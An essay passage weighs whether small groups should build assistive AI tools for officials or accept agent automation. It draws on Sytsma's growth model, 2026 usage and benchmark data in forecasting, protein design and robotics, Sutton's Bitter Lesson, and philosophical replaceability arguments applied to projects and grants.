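Tobias Sytsma, a researcher at the think tank RAND, has tried to put a number on the economic incentive. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, compares an imaginary Tool World, where AI only ever assists people, with an Agent World, where it can replace them completely. In the Tool World, output Y depends on capital K, the level of technology A and the number of human workers L:

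Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

In the Agent World, N agents join the workforce, and each does the work of ω people:

Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1−α)

Sytsma sets α, which governs how much capital contributes, at 0.35 and lets ω range from 1 to 10. The number of agents grows with the stock of computing hardware, so the workforce can expand much faster than the population. Research raises A in both worlds but gets harder as knowledge accumulates. Tools make human researchers 10–90% more productive, while agents do research themselves, each at least as well as a person. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain values at random.

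| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

On average, the Agent World's economy in 2045 is 3.55 times the size of the Tool World's, but a few runs with explosive growth pull that average up. Compounding the median growth rates over twenty years gives a ratio of only about 1.65. In 2% of runs, the Tool World's economy ends up slightly larger, because agents in those runs are inefficient and computing is scarce.

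Much of the difference comes from the model's assumptions. Sytsma calls the result unsurprising, since the model limits growth in the Tool World to the pace of human population growth and removes that limit in the Agent World. Tools in the model raise output only through research, so software that lets an official handle twice as many appeals adds nothing directly. Sytsma also assumes that agents are safe and can fully replace people, and that the transition causes no disruption. He notes that studies find that current AI complements human workers, which would make growth in the Agent World much slower.

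The benefits also come late and unevenly. Growth barely improves where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, while economies that reach 90% or more add at least 25 percentage points to annual growth by 2045. A cautious government might therefore gain little from adopting agents only partially.

Sytsma calculates that the Tool World would need other benefits, such as safety, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's GDP to make up for the lost output by 2045. He considers that a fairly low bar if agents bring a risk of catastrophe. But a company deciding what to sell does not bear most of that risk, and the model leaves out competition between countries. The model supports the sceptics' claim that the incentive to build agents is large, but it does not show that nobody could resist it.

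### Work whose purpose is a person's own judgement

Gwern thinks people want results and accept advice only as a stopgap. On this view, people who use Google Maps really want to be at their destination without having driven there, not to get good directions. Shahidi and colleagues also treat demand for agents as demand for outcomes. They expect people to delegate when an agent would make better decisions than they would, or when delegating would take much less effort and the decisions would be about as good or even a little worse.

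That is convincing for driving, but even better agents cannot replace a person when the purpose of the work is for that person to understand something or make up their own mind. A student who gets an agent to write an essay has not learned what the essay was meant to teach. A minister who has to defend a clinic's closure in parliament needs to understand the reasons for it.

Many decisions fall in between. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house with buying one. A seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, which is easy to explain to an AI agent. A buyer cares about the commute, the schools, the layout and dozens of other things, and cannot list them all in advance. Closing a clinic is more like buying a house in this respect. Shahidi and colleagues expect the difference between these two kinds of decision to help predict where people adopt agents, and they think agents will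 have to learn when to leave a decision to the person.

The weakness of this reply is that the software's buyer may not value the judgement. A department that wants to settle appeals cheaply may see an official's understanding as an expense unless the law or voters require it. Workers might want tools that keep them employable, but their employers usually choose the software.

### How people used AI in 2026

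In November 2025, 52% of conversations on Claude.ai were what Anthropic calls augmentation, in which people learn, get feedback or work through a task with the model. Another 45% were automation, which had been more common than augmentation in the company's previous report. Augmentation rose slightly to 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land. But in the November data, Anthropic found that automation dominated among businesses that connect their own software to Claude.

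Anthropic's categories do not quite match the distinction between agents and assistive tools. Asking Claude to edit an email and then make it more casual counts as automation, even though the person reads the email and decides whether to send it. The stable figures for Claude.ai may also miss a shift in other products. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) described the rapid growth of Claude Code and Cowork, where the model can work on its own for hours.

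That report also compared how people use different products for the same kinds of work. The median blog post took 13 exchanges in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. On a five-point scale of how much the model decides for itself, Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher. About two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more of the same tasks, and the rest from a different mix of work.

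People stayed involved when they used Claude for better-paid work. In chat and Cowork conversations, Claude produced more text per turn on tasks from the highest-paid third of occupations than on tasks from the lowest-paid third, but users also took about one and a half times as many turns. In a linked survey of about 9,700 users, over half hoped for a future working with AI on something meaningful, and just over half wanted AI to take over the tedious parts of their jobs. These users are far from typical, since about 30% work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers.

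The difference between products remained when the model was the same, which is the most encouraging result for small toolmakers. Among conversations that used Anthropic's Sonnet model, Claude Code sessions still scored 0.26 points higher for autonomy. Some people probably choose Claude Code because they already want to delegate, so the product's design may not explain the whole difference. But to the extent that design matters, a small company could build a more assistive product on a frontier company's model without training its own.

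## Whether general models make hand-built tools obsolete

When a small company builds a tool on a frontier company's model, the next model may be able to do the same job without the tool. People who raise this worry often cite Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computing power work best in the end, by a large margin. He argued that most researchers work as if the computing available to them were constant, in which case building in human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a system. But computing keeps getting cheaper, so a cruder method can overtake a clever one in a little more time than a research project usually takes.

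Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of positions, which disappointed researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks that learned what to look for beat programs that people had designed to search for edges and simple shapes. Sutton accepted that human knowledge helps at first, but he thought that progress based on it levels off. He wanted researchers to build in only the methods of discovery, so as to create "AI agents that can discover like we can".

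People often draw broader conclusions from Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" than it supports. Sutton compared ways of doing research over decades, so the essay gives a toolmaker little help in judging whether a product will still be useful in eighteen months. He also wrote about general methods, which are different from general models. AlphaGo could play only Go, but it fits the lesson well because it relied on self-play and computing power. A chatbot that depends on pages of handwritten instructions fits less well, even though it can discuss almost any subject. The essay also doesn't address whether users trust a system or whether a ministry will let the system read its files.

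The argument can also be applied to products. A frontier model falls short at some task, so a small team improves the results by adding prompts, rules and code based on what it knows about the task. Then a new model arrives that has learned the same things from data and computing, and the team's work becomes obsolete. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt take this possibility seriously, and add that a tool may also stop working with new systems. Several models can be replaced during a two-year grant.

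Suppose the ten-person group tests its argument analyser on 100 briefings, each with one planted flaw. Today's model finds 60 of the flaws alone and 75 inside the tool. The next model finds 80 alone, but the group can put it inside the tool too. If the combination also finds 80, the extension is right. If it finds 88, the tool catches 8 of the 20 flaws the next model misses, or 40%, slightly better than the 15 of 40 (37.5%) it caught with today's model. The useful comparison is therefore between the next model with and without the tool. Few published tests make that comparison directly.

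### Forecasting

The forecasting platform Metaculus comes fairly close. For *FutureEval*, its staff run major models on a fixed prompt and hold tournaments where developers' own bots compete for $175,000 a year in prizes. A leading bot is usually a frontier model plus a scaffold, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. A scaffold is code around the model that might search the news, break a question into parts or combine several forecasts.

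These systems now do about as well as very good human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they led by 20.03 points. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot.

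People and bots compete together in the summer Metaculus Cup. On 20 August 2026, a bot called laertes was leading with 661 points, and the best person had 621. The bots cassi and manticAI were fourth and fifth. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gives these standings. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that came third in the spring Cup. AFP reported that AI systems held the top two places when the contest ended in September.

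Better models probably explain much of the improvement since 2025, but how developers build their bots seems to matter too. Developers can all buy much the same models, yet Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. Some of that gap may come from entrants who used cheaper models, and choosing the ten best bots also favors those that were lucky.

The spring results also suggest that purpose-built systems beat bare models. In May 2026, Metaculus's ratings showed AI approaching the combined forecast of the site's users but still far from the professionals, as Astral Codex Ten noted. The ten best bots in the spring tournament, working as a team, trailed the professionals by only 1.25 points. This isn't a clean test, because the scoring differs and averaging ten forecasts helps any team, but I still consider it moderate evidence.

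It is harder to say which parts of a bot help. Among 42 bots in the spring tournament, none of the 33 features examined had a statistically reliable link with the score after correction for the number of comparisons. Scores did tend to be higher when the developers had spent more hours on the bot, when it checked similar questions or prediction markets, and when it used GPT-5.4 for the final forecast.

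### Protein design

Protein designers often divide the work among several specialised models. One generates a three-dimensional shape, another finds an amino-acid sequence that should fold into it, and a third predicts whether the result will fold and bind as intended. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described general models that generate both shapes and sequences using only reasoning and ordinary code.

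GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets, and the protein company Onava tested some of the designs in the laboratory. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) bound, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), which compares this with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model. The two rates come from separate experiments, so they can be compared only roughly. Success also varied a lot by target. The Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 designs that bound to one target and only one that bound to another.

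In that experiment, specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes and chose which candidates to test. The 10.9% therefore measures a combined system, and nobody can tell from it how the general model would have done alone.

In a second experiment, the models wrote new sequences for existing structures. They redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of 182 new sequences (70%) bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies, 179 (66%) still bound to their targets.

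General models have overtaken specialised ones on some computer benchmarks. In MotifBench, where the task is to build a protein around a specified piece, OpenAI's best internal model succeeded on 43.7% of designs, against 27.8% for the specialised RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, but it scored 93% at predicting how small molecules fit into proteins, against 50% for the specialised DiffDock-L. oaoage also reports weak results at predicting a whole structure from its sequence, and notes OpenAI's warning that the models may have memorised parts of some benchmarks.

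This should worry a company whose only product proposes protein shapes. But the case only partly fits Sutton's essay, because RFdiffusion is itself a neural network that learned from experimentally solved protein structures. A general model that beats it is one learned system beating another. The solved structures remain valuable for training and testing later models.

### Robotics

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model practised ten tasks five times each, in a new scene every time, and kept only the files it had written, such as notes and code. It then attempted each task in ten more scenes, starting each with a fresh copy of those files.

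| Model | Full successes in 100 scored attempts | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Loading a dishwasher was much harder. In 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the rack. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

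This test supports the extension in one important way, because the models wrote their own tools. Their notes and code from five practice runs replaced the instructions that a small team would otherwise have written by hand.

General models have also improved quickly. The robotics company XDOF tested OpenAI's models on a real two-armed robot, repeating each of 16 tasks 30 times. The success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. In the index behind Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), language models now rank first and second, ahead of every dedicated robot-control system.

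Dedicated systems have kept some advantages. In RoboColiseum, a simulated contest in October, four general models beat specialised ones at following instructions and understanding space. But all four did worse than Paimon, a specialised control model, at manipulation tasks such as opening doors and pouring, according to *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* from the Chinese outlet 新智元. GPT-6.2 Astra was not in that contest, so the order may already have changed. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay hosted by MIT, points out that language models respond slowly between commands and may be less reliable than established systems where safety matters.

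How well a model controls a robot depends heavily on how people connect the two. Anthropic found that its models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. RoboColiseum removed parts of its control system one at a time. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average time rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes. In another trial, a model failed to lift a pot until the researchers told it to hold the handles.

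A better model could infer on its own that pots have handles, but it would still need a sensor to measure how far the robot's hand had missed.

### Which parts of a tool survive a new model

That difference suggests a rough rule. A part of a tool lasts if it gives the model something the model could not learn or work out on its own. The table applies this rule to the parts of a typical tool, from least to most durable.

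| Part | What a better model does to it | How well it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and workflow code | Follows the steps without instructions, or writes its own | Badly |
| Interfaces | Needs fewer hints, but still needs information and controls | Fairly well |
| Datasets | Learns from them | Well, while the data stay relevant |
| Evaluation methods | Gets full marks on particular tests | Well, if people keep writing new tests |
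| User trust | May behave in ways that users don't expect | Well, if someone checks each new model |
| Institutional access | Changes little directly | Very well, unless a rival gains access too |

The evidence is strongest for the top of the table. Placing trust and access at the bottom is a judgement, because none of the three cases measured them. A frontier company can gain access quickly by giving a government free licences.

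Evaluation methods become obsolete in different ways. XDOF expects models to reach the top of its robot benchmark soon, after which the benchmark will no longer separate good models from better ones. Metaculus avoids this by asking about events that have not happened yet, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. The argument analyser's planted flaws would need replacing for the same reason, but the group's procedure for planting flaws and checking with officials which ones matter would work on any model.

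Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend curating high-quality datasets over building additions for a specific model, because datasets depend less on how current AI systems work. They also suggest aiming for benefits in the near future, which is easier to predict. For the ten-person group, this might mean collecting past decisions along with the evidence officials had, the objections they considered and what happened afterwards. If the group published the collection, frontier companies could train on it and make the group's product unnecessary, but officials would still get better help with their reasoning.

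Workflow code can still be worth writing. The group may reasonably spend a month on code that gives officials a better tool for half a year, expecting to throw it away afterwards. Spending most of a two-year grant on such code would be a mistake.

### Whether language models themselves follow the lesson

The advice about datasets depends partly on where AI systems will get their knowledge, and Sutton disagrees with much of the industry about that. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he granted that large language models use massive computing power, but said that they also rely on a great deal of human knowledge. He expected them to reach the limits of human data and be overtaken by systems that learn from their own experience, which would be another case of the bitter lesson. He also objected that predicting text gives a model no real goal in the world, so there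 is no way to tell whether it acted well.

Patel replied that what a model learns from human text gives it a starting point for learning from experience. Frontier companies now combine the two, using verifiable rewards to train models that have already learned from text. Results since then support Patel's view that such models can go beyond what people already know. De Neufville had doubted that language models could produce insights close to the frontier of human knowledge, but dropped the doubt once they were solving important open problems in mathematics. Sutton also recommends training by trial and error, however, so this success does not settle whether learning from text or from experience will matter more later.

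If Sutton is right about the long run, examples of good human reasoning will become less valuable as training data, but ways of telling good decisions from bad ones will stay valuable. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay by Sutton and his colleague David Silver, gives the example of AlphaProof, a mathematical system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people. Software that checks proofs then allowed it to produce 100 million more.

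Nothing comparable exists for a decision to close a clinic. If the group found a reliable way to score such decisions, its work could outlast many generations of models. But companies could also use the score to train agents that make the decisions alone, which might help to replace the officials the group set out to assist.

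## The replaceability argument: if one project stops, another takes its place

Even if the ten-person group avoids all these dangers and builds a tool that officials use for years, a sceptic can object that somebody else would have built it. People have long used the same reasoning to excuse harmful work, and philosophers examined that excuse well before anyone used the reasoning to discount good work.

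### From an excuse for harm to a discount on good

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation, Glover, 2003). In his main example, a scientist takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that the country should not be doing this research, but points out, correctly, that somebody else would otherwise take the job. Glover thought this argument was very hard to answer for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. Yet it seems to excuse almost anything, even working as a hired killer, since somebody else will always be willing to do it.

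Glover separated this excuse from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter, which small funders also hear a lot. He answered the claim about size with a story in which a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice one missing bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concluded that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, objects to dividing up harm this way, but also thinks that single acts in such cases do make a difference.

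A modest grant can likewise do a modest amount of good, however large the problem is. But that doesn't answer the weapons scientist, who may contribute a lot but argues that the work would have happened anyway.

Glover replied that the scientist has left out the side effects. The other people who want the job probably don't choose work by how much it benefits society, so a scientist who does could refuse and do something more useful elsewhere. A refusal on principle may also make weapons research a little less respectable among colleagues. A scientist who takes the job in order to work as slowly as possible has to keep up a constant deception, and the dishonesty may carry over into life outside work. Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover called these spirals. For example, when fewer people buy a weak currency, confidence in it drops, and even fewer people buy it. Glover admitted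 that side effects are not always decisive, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do better to accept.

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, applied the reasoning to jobs that do good. In his example, Sophie, a graduate, could become a doctor for a charity in the developing world and save ten lives a week. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned this one down, the charity would hire someone slightly less efficient who would save nine. Sophie's counterfactual impact is therefore one life a week.

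MacAskill's alternative for Sophie was a career paying $150,000 a year, of which she would donate two-thirds. If she refused that job, somebody else would take it too, but they would be unlikely to give much of the salary away. He guessed that a typical graduate could do 40 times as much good by donating as by working for a charity. The donations would pay for two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective, and half the good the graduate would have done as a charity worker would happen anyway, which gives 2 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 40. In this general estimate, he assumed that only half of a charity worker's contribution was replaceable, compared with 90% in Sophie's case.

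### The general form

The calculation for Sophie is a special case of a longer formula:

impact = V − pR + D

V is what a person achieves in a post, and p is the chance that someone else would have filled it. R is what that substitute would have achieved there. D is the expected value of what the substitute does elsewhere instead, minus any losses this causes. The formula compares a world where Sophie takes the post with one where she stays out of the field, so what she could achieve in another career must be calculated separately.

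MacAskill's version sets p at 1 and D at 0, which gives 10 − 9 = 1 life a week. If there is a 50% chance that the post would have stayed empty, Sophie's impact rises to 10 − 0.5 × 9 = 5.5 lives a week, even though she and her rival are each as good at the job as before. When the likely substitute is nearly as good, the result depends mostly on whether there would be a substitute.

The last term can matter just as much. Suppose three charities have one post each and four doctors are available. Sophie would save ten lives a week wherever she worked, and the others would save nine, seven and five. With Sophie, the best three doctors fill the posts and save 10 + 9 + 7 = 26 lives a week. Without her, the other three save 9 + 7 + 5 = 21. Sophie's impact is five lives a week, even though all the posts would have been filled without her, because the doctor she displaces takes another post from someone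 less effective. Comparing Sophie only with the doctor she displaces would put her impact at one life a week.

MacAskill acknowledged in a footnote that replacement can be much more complicated than in his example. He left the complications out because they did not affect his basic philosophical point, but they matter a great deal to anyone using the result to choose a job or a grant.

### How much one more supplier adds

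Nobody can trace every such chain of moves through a large labour market, so economists estimate the overall result from how employers and other workers respond to a newcomer. In the standard model, which 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* sets out, one more person willing to work in a field pushes wages down very slightly. Employers then create some extra jobs, and some other workers leave for better pay elsewhere.

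An elasticity measures how strongly each side responds to the wage. If the demand elasticity is 1 in absolute value, employers offer 1% more jobs when wages fall by 1%. If the supply elasticity is 1, the same fall makes 1% of workers leave. One newcomer then raises the total number of people working in the field by

|demand elasticity| ÷ (|demand elasticity| + supply elasticity).

In a field of 1,000 workers where the elasticities of labour supply and demand are both 1, a newcomer lowers wages by 0.05%, so employers create half a job and half a worker leaves. In practice, this means a 50% chance of one extra job. If the supply elasticity is 3, because workers can easily move to another industry, wages fall by only 0.025%. Employers then create a quarter of a job, and three-quarters of the newcomer's contribution replaces work that someone else would have done.

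A real employer will not react to a change of 0.05%. But if 1,000 newcomers together would move the market, each has on average a thousandth of that effect. Usually a newcomer makes no difference, but occasionally one makes a difference of a whole job.

The result varies widely between fields. 80,000 Hours puts it close to zero where licences or training places limit the number of jobs, as for British barristers. In banking and consultancy it is probably under a half, because workers have skills that other industries want. In charities it may be between a half and one, since people who badly want to do the work will not leave over a small drop in pay. If so, replaceability is relatively weak in charity work, the kind of work MacAskill used to illustrate it.

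The model treats all workers as equally good, so it leaves out the difference between Sophie's ten lives and her rival's nine. Economists also know very little about the elasticities in particular industries.

### The retreat from strong replaceability

Some employers do not fit the model. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, gives the example of Jane Street, a trading firm popular with people who plan to give away much of what they earn. In his account, the firm has no fixed number of posts and hires everyone it can find who is good enough. Someone who joins such a firm takes nobody's place, and if they turn the job down, the firm has one fewer employee. Kuhn adds that hiring decisions are so opaque that in most real cases the replaceability argument either fails or is impossible to check.

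Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on Kuhn's essay that the firm must have chosen its threshold somehow. As more people go into finance, an extra trader earns the firm less, so the firm will gradually become choosier. He therefore expected the long-run effect to be much closer to the standard model. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, suggested in another comment that one more entrant typically adds between 0.2 and 0.8 jobs. None of the three thought the number was usually close to zero.

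80,000 Hours had helped to make the argument popular, but in 2015 it published a correction, *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. It said that many skilled jobs stay empty if the best candidate turns them down. Employers often report that the next candidate is much worse, and anyone who loses out can take another useful job. The organisation admitted that it had sometimes suggested that people's direct impact in a job was typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful careers. It apologised for oversimplifying the argument in a misleading way and for being slow to correct it. It feared that it had put some people off valuable jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours itself.

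Under the correction, what people achieve directly is still distinct from the difference they make, but that difference is not usually tiny. If half of someone's contribution would have happened without them, the other half is still a large difference when the total benefit or harm is large.

### From jobs to projects and grants

The formula also works for projects, with a few changes. Only one person can hold a post, but a ministry can buy two argument analysers, and a company may launch its own whether or not the group does. In that case, the group's impact is whatever its tool adds to the company's. So p has to be the chance that the group's work determines whether a rival supplies the ministry.

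A grant can be replaceable because another funder might have supported the same group, or because another group might have built the same tool. If another funder would have paid, the grant frees that funder's money. If the two funders have similar priorities, the money will probably go to a project that the first funder values almost as highly, so little is lost. If their priorities are quite different, the grant has in effect paid for something the first funder may not care about.

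The supplier's aims matter even more than the funder's. In the earlier example, the group's tool prevented 72 bad decisions in three years. Suppose there is a 50% chance that another supplier would have served the ministry from the start, and that the group's arrival keeps it out. Leaving D aside, the group's impact depends on what that supplier would have sold:

| What the other supplier would have sold | Bad decisions it would have prevented | The group's impact |
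|---|---|---|
| An equally good tool | 72 | 72 − 36 = 36 |
| A tool that flatters officials to win renewals | 30 | 72 − 15 = 57 |
| An agent that decides worse than officials would alone | −20 | 72 + 10 = 82 |

In the last row, the group achieves more than its tool does directly, because it also keeps something harmful out of the ministry. The group is therefore replaceable only if another supplier would have provided the ministry with the same benefit, which here includes leaving the decisions to officials.

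The aims of whoever loses the contract also affect D. A charity might move its staff to another assistive tool, while a company might move its engineers to its agent business. If the agents do harm, D is negative and the group's impact falls. So the figure of 82 is too high if the company is kept out of one ministry and simply takes its agent to another.

Some people justify staying in work they consider dangerous by arguing that their replacement would have different aims. A commenter on *Do you work at an AI lab?*, an online appeal for staff to resign, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at over 50% but argues against quitting, because whoever took the job would probably be almost as good at making AI more capable and would care far less about the risk. This argument holds only if p is high. If frontier companies hire everyone who is good enough, as Kuhn thinks Jane Street does,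 a resignation may leave the company with one fewer researcher.

The elasticity formula suggests where small projects add most. If start-ups can easily enter and leave a market, as with general-purpose writing assistants, supply is elastic and one more product mostly displaces others. A tool that officials would use but no company expects to profit from has no rivals to displace, so almost all of its output is extra. Neither elasticity is known for argument analysers, but funders can gather simpler evidence. 80,000 Hours advises job applicants to ask an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. A funder can ask other funders whether they would pay for a project if it didn't, and check how many of the projects it rejected went ahead anyway.

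### The symmetry objection

The replaceability argument applies to both assistive tools and agents. If another project would soon replace a halted assistive project, another would also replace a halted agent project, probably sooner, because there is more money in agents. So if replaceability makes it pointless to steer AI, it should make it just as pointless to try to speed up automation.

Companies that build agents seldom draw that conclusion. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* predicts a shortage of realistic training environments. Barnett and colleagues, who founded Mechanize, consider full automation inevitable, but the company still wants to end the shortage to "accelerate progress toward a fully automated economy".

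If rivals would have built equally good environments by the same date, Mechanize accelerated nothing, and engineers who wanted to bring automation closer had no reason to join. If Mechanize instead brought full automation forward by three months, inevitability might excuse what happens after those months, but not what happens during them. A firm that takes credit for hastening automation therefore cannot excuse the acceleration by claiming to be replaceable.

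Barnett and colleagues also think full automation is desirable, because they expect it to bring material abundance and cures that could greatly extend people's lives. Anyone who agrees doesn't need the excuse of inevitability, but the benefits then have to justify the work on their own. Keller, though also something of a technological determinist, argues in *Water Above the Ocean* that their case for the benefits is far too thin, and warns that moving faster gives society less time to adapt and prepare. Keller writes that people who choose to speed things up "should not pretend that we are innocent agents of gravity".

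The best answer to the symmetry objection is that people can sometimes change when a technology arrives even if they can't change its direction. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. On this view, a company can get agents built sooner, but nobody can permanently replace them with assistive tools. It is therefore consistent to try to hasten automation while believing that steering it is impossible.

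But this answer gives up replaceability as an objection to steering. If a small company can make training environments arrive three months sooner, the ten-person group can presumably do the same for reasoning tools, and officials might then get the tools before they get agents. The determinist can call this pointless only by arguing that agents will displace the tools before the tools achieve anything lasting. That may be true, but it is an argument about being outcompeted rather than about replaceability.

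The determinist can still argue that a month gained by acceleration is worth more than a month gained by steering. If training environments are a bottleneck, relieving it three months early may bring every later advance forward too, whereas a tool for one ministry speeds up little else. However, an obvious bottleneck also attracts rivals. The market for environments already has several suppliers and large customers, so the three months may shrink to a few weeks.

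### Doing harm that others would do anyway

Many people think some acts are wrong even if they make no difference. In an example from 80,000 Hours, a hitman is about to shoot someone, but it would still be wrong for another person to shoot the victim a moment earlier. Bernard Williams's example is closer to ordinary working life. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them and knows that a keener chemist will take it if he refuses. Williams thought George's own commitments gave him a strong reason to refuse anyway.

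MacAskill accepts this about George but denies that it rules out every controversial career. If Sophie took an engineering job at a petrochemical company, she would emit no more carbon dioxide than the person who would otherwise have taken it, and she could donate her salary. Nobody would be worse off, so even the victims of climate change would want her to take the job. This assumes the company would fill the post anyway. If Sophie's entry adds half a job to the industry, as it does when the two elasticities are equal, emissions will probably rise and some people will be worse off.

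The defence of arms sales has the same weakness. It claims that selling arms to oppressive regimes changes nothing because they would get weapons elsewhere. Christensen calls this the "inconsequence argument" in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*. *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020) replies that the sales often leave the victims worse off.

For AI, the strength of the moral objection depends on the harm. It has little force against automation itself, because few people think a firm wrongs workers merely by selling a machine that does their job more cheaply. It has far more force against someone who believes, like the commenter on the appeal to lab staff, that the work will probably kill everyone.

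## The case for acting early: what a temporary lead is worth

A person can accept the whole replaceability argument and still think the ten-person group should build its tool. If a company would release an equally good one eight months later, the group's contribution is to make such a tool available eight months earlier, and the value of that depends on what officials have to decide in that time. Most people who defend steering make this kind of argument.

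Forethought, a research organisation, made the argument in a March 2025 essay on protecting humanity from existential risks, catastrophes that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Forethought found it hard to imagine anyone bringing a key application forward by decades. It thought obviously profitable or fashionable applications might be sped up by only weeks or a few months, but that many months or even years might be possible for applications that are less profitable, harder to envision or held up by something other than AI.

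### Which tools to speed up, and how

The group's argument analyser, like AI forecasters and fact-checkers, is what Forethought calls an epistemic application, a tool that helps people work out what is true. Forethought also wants tools that help people reach agreements. In a podcast about the essay, Vaintrob imagines a negotiation in which each party has an AI delegate that knows its preferences. The delegates try far more proposals than human negotiators have time for, then bring back a deal that everyone might accept. A third set of tools targets particular dangers, for example by automating AI safety research or detecting new pathogens. Forethought acknowledges that agreement tools could also do harm, since a clique might use them to hold on to power or to make extortion more credible.

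Forethought suggests four ways to bring such tools forward:

- Prepare data and scoring methods, such as a collection of mistakes that officials made and later recognised, so that developers can use them as soon as models are good enough.
- Write scaffolding around existing models, or fine-tune them for the task.
- Persuade companies and governments to set aside computing power. As AI does more of the research, the people who allocate chips will increasingly decide which applications advance first.
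- Remove obstacles that have little to do with AI, by designing a better interface, meeting a ministry's privacy rules or earning its trust.

A ten-person group can do most of this, though it has little say in how a frontier company uses its chips. Vaintrob thinks models can often do a job months before anyone builds a usable product for it, because few people are building applications compared with the money and interest available. Officials may wait especially long for one, since they spend little on technology.

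Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt prefer speeding up helpful applications to slowing down harmful ones, because fewer people will object and a group can do it without anyone's agreement. A technology arrives when the fastest supplier delivers it. Suppose three companies would deliver argument analysers in months 18, 20 and 23. A group that delivers one in month 10 brings the arrival date forward by eight months on its own. Delaying it to month 23 would require stopping the first two companies and making sure that nobody took their place. People who build harmful applications have the same advantage, since they don't need permission either.

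Forethought concluded that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on these applications, which is a large share given that it expects the leads to be temporary.

### What shrinks a lead

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also explain how an acceleration can shrink to almost nothing. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. A company that planned its own analyser may see the group's product and move its engineers elsewhere, so that when the grant ends, the field is roughly where it would have been anyway. Automation may later allow a rival to copy in an afternoon what took the group a year. These risks add to the danger that the next model makes the tool obsolete.

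They do not think these problems are decisive. The market may take a year or two to adjust, and a group can choose work that customers won't pay for, or work that is slow to automate because it depends on people. It can also attract other investors by showing that an application is valuable. But choosing work that customers won't pay for conflicts with attracting investors. An unprofitable tool probably has the longest lead, because no company is about to build it, yet nobody may maintain it when the grant runs out.

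Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) was more doubtful about small technical improvements, predicting that many would stop mattering within a couple of years. One of its guidelines was to "avoid building stuff that others will build better". But it argued that short-lived demonstrations could still have some value, because a working AI forecaster might persuade governments and AI companies to prepare for better ones.

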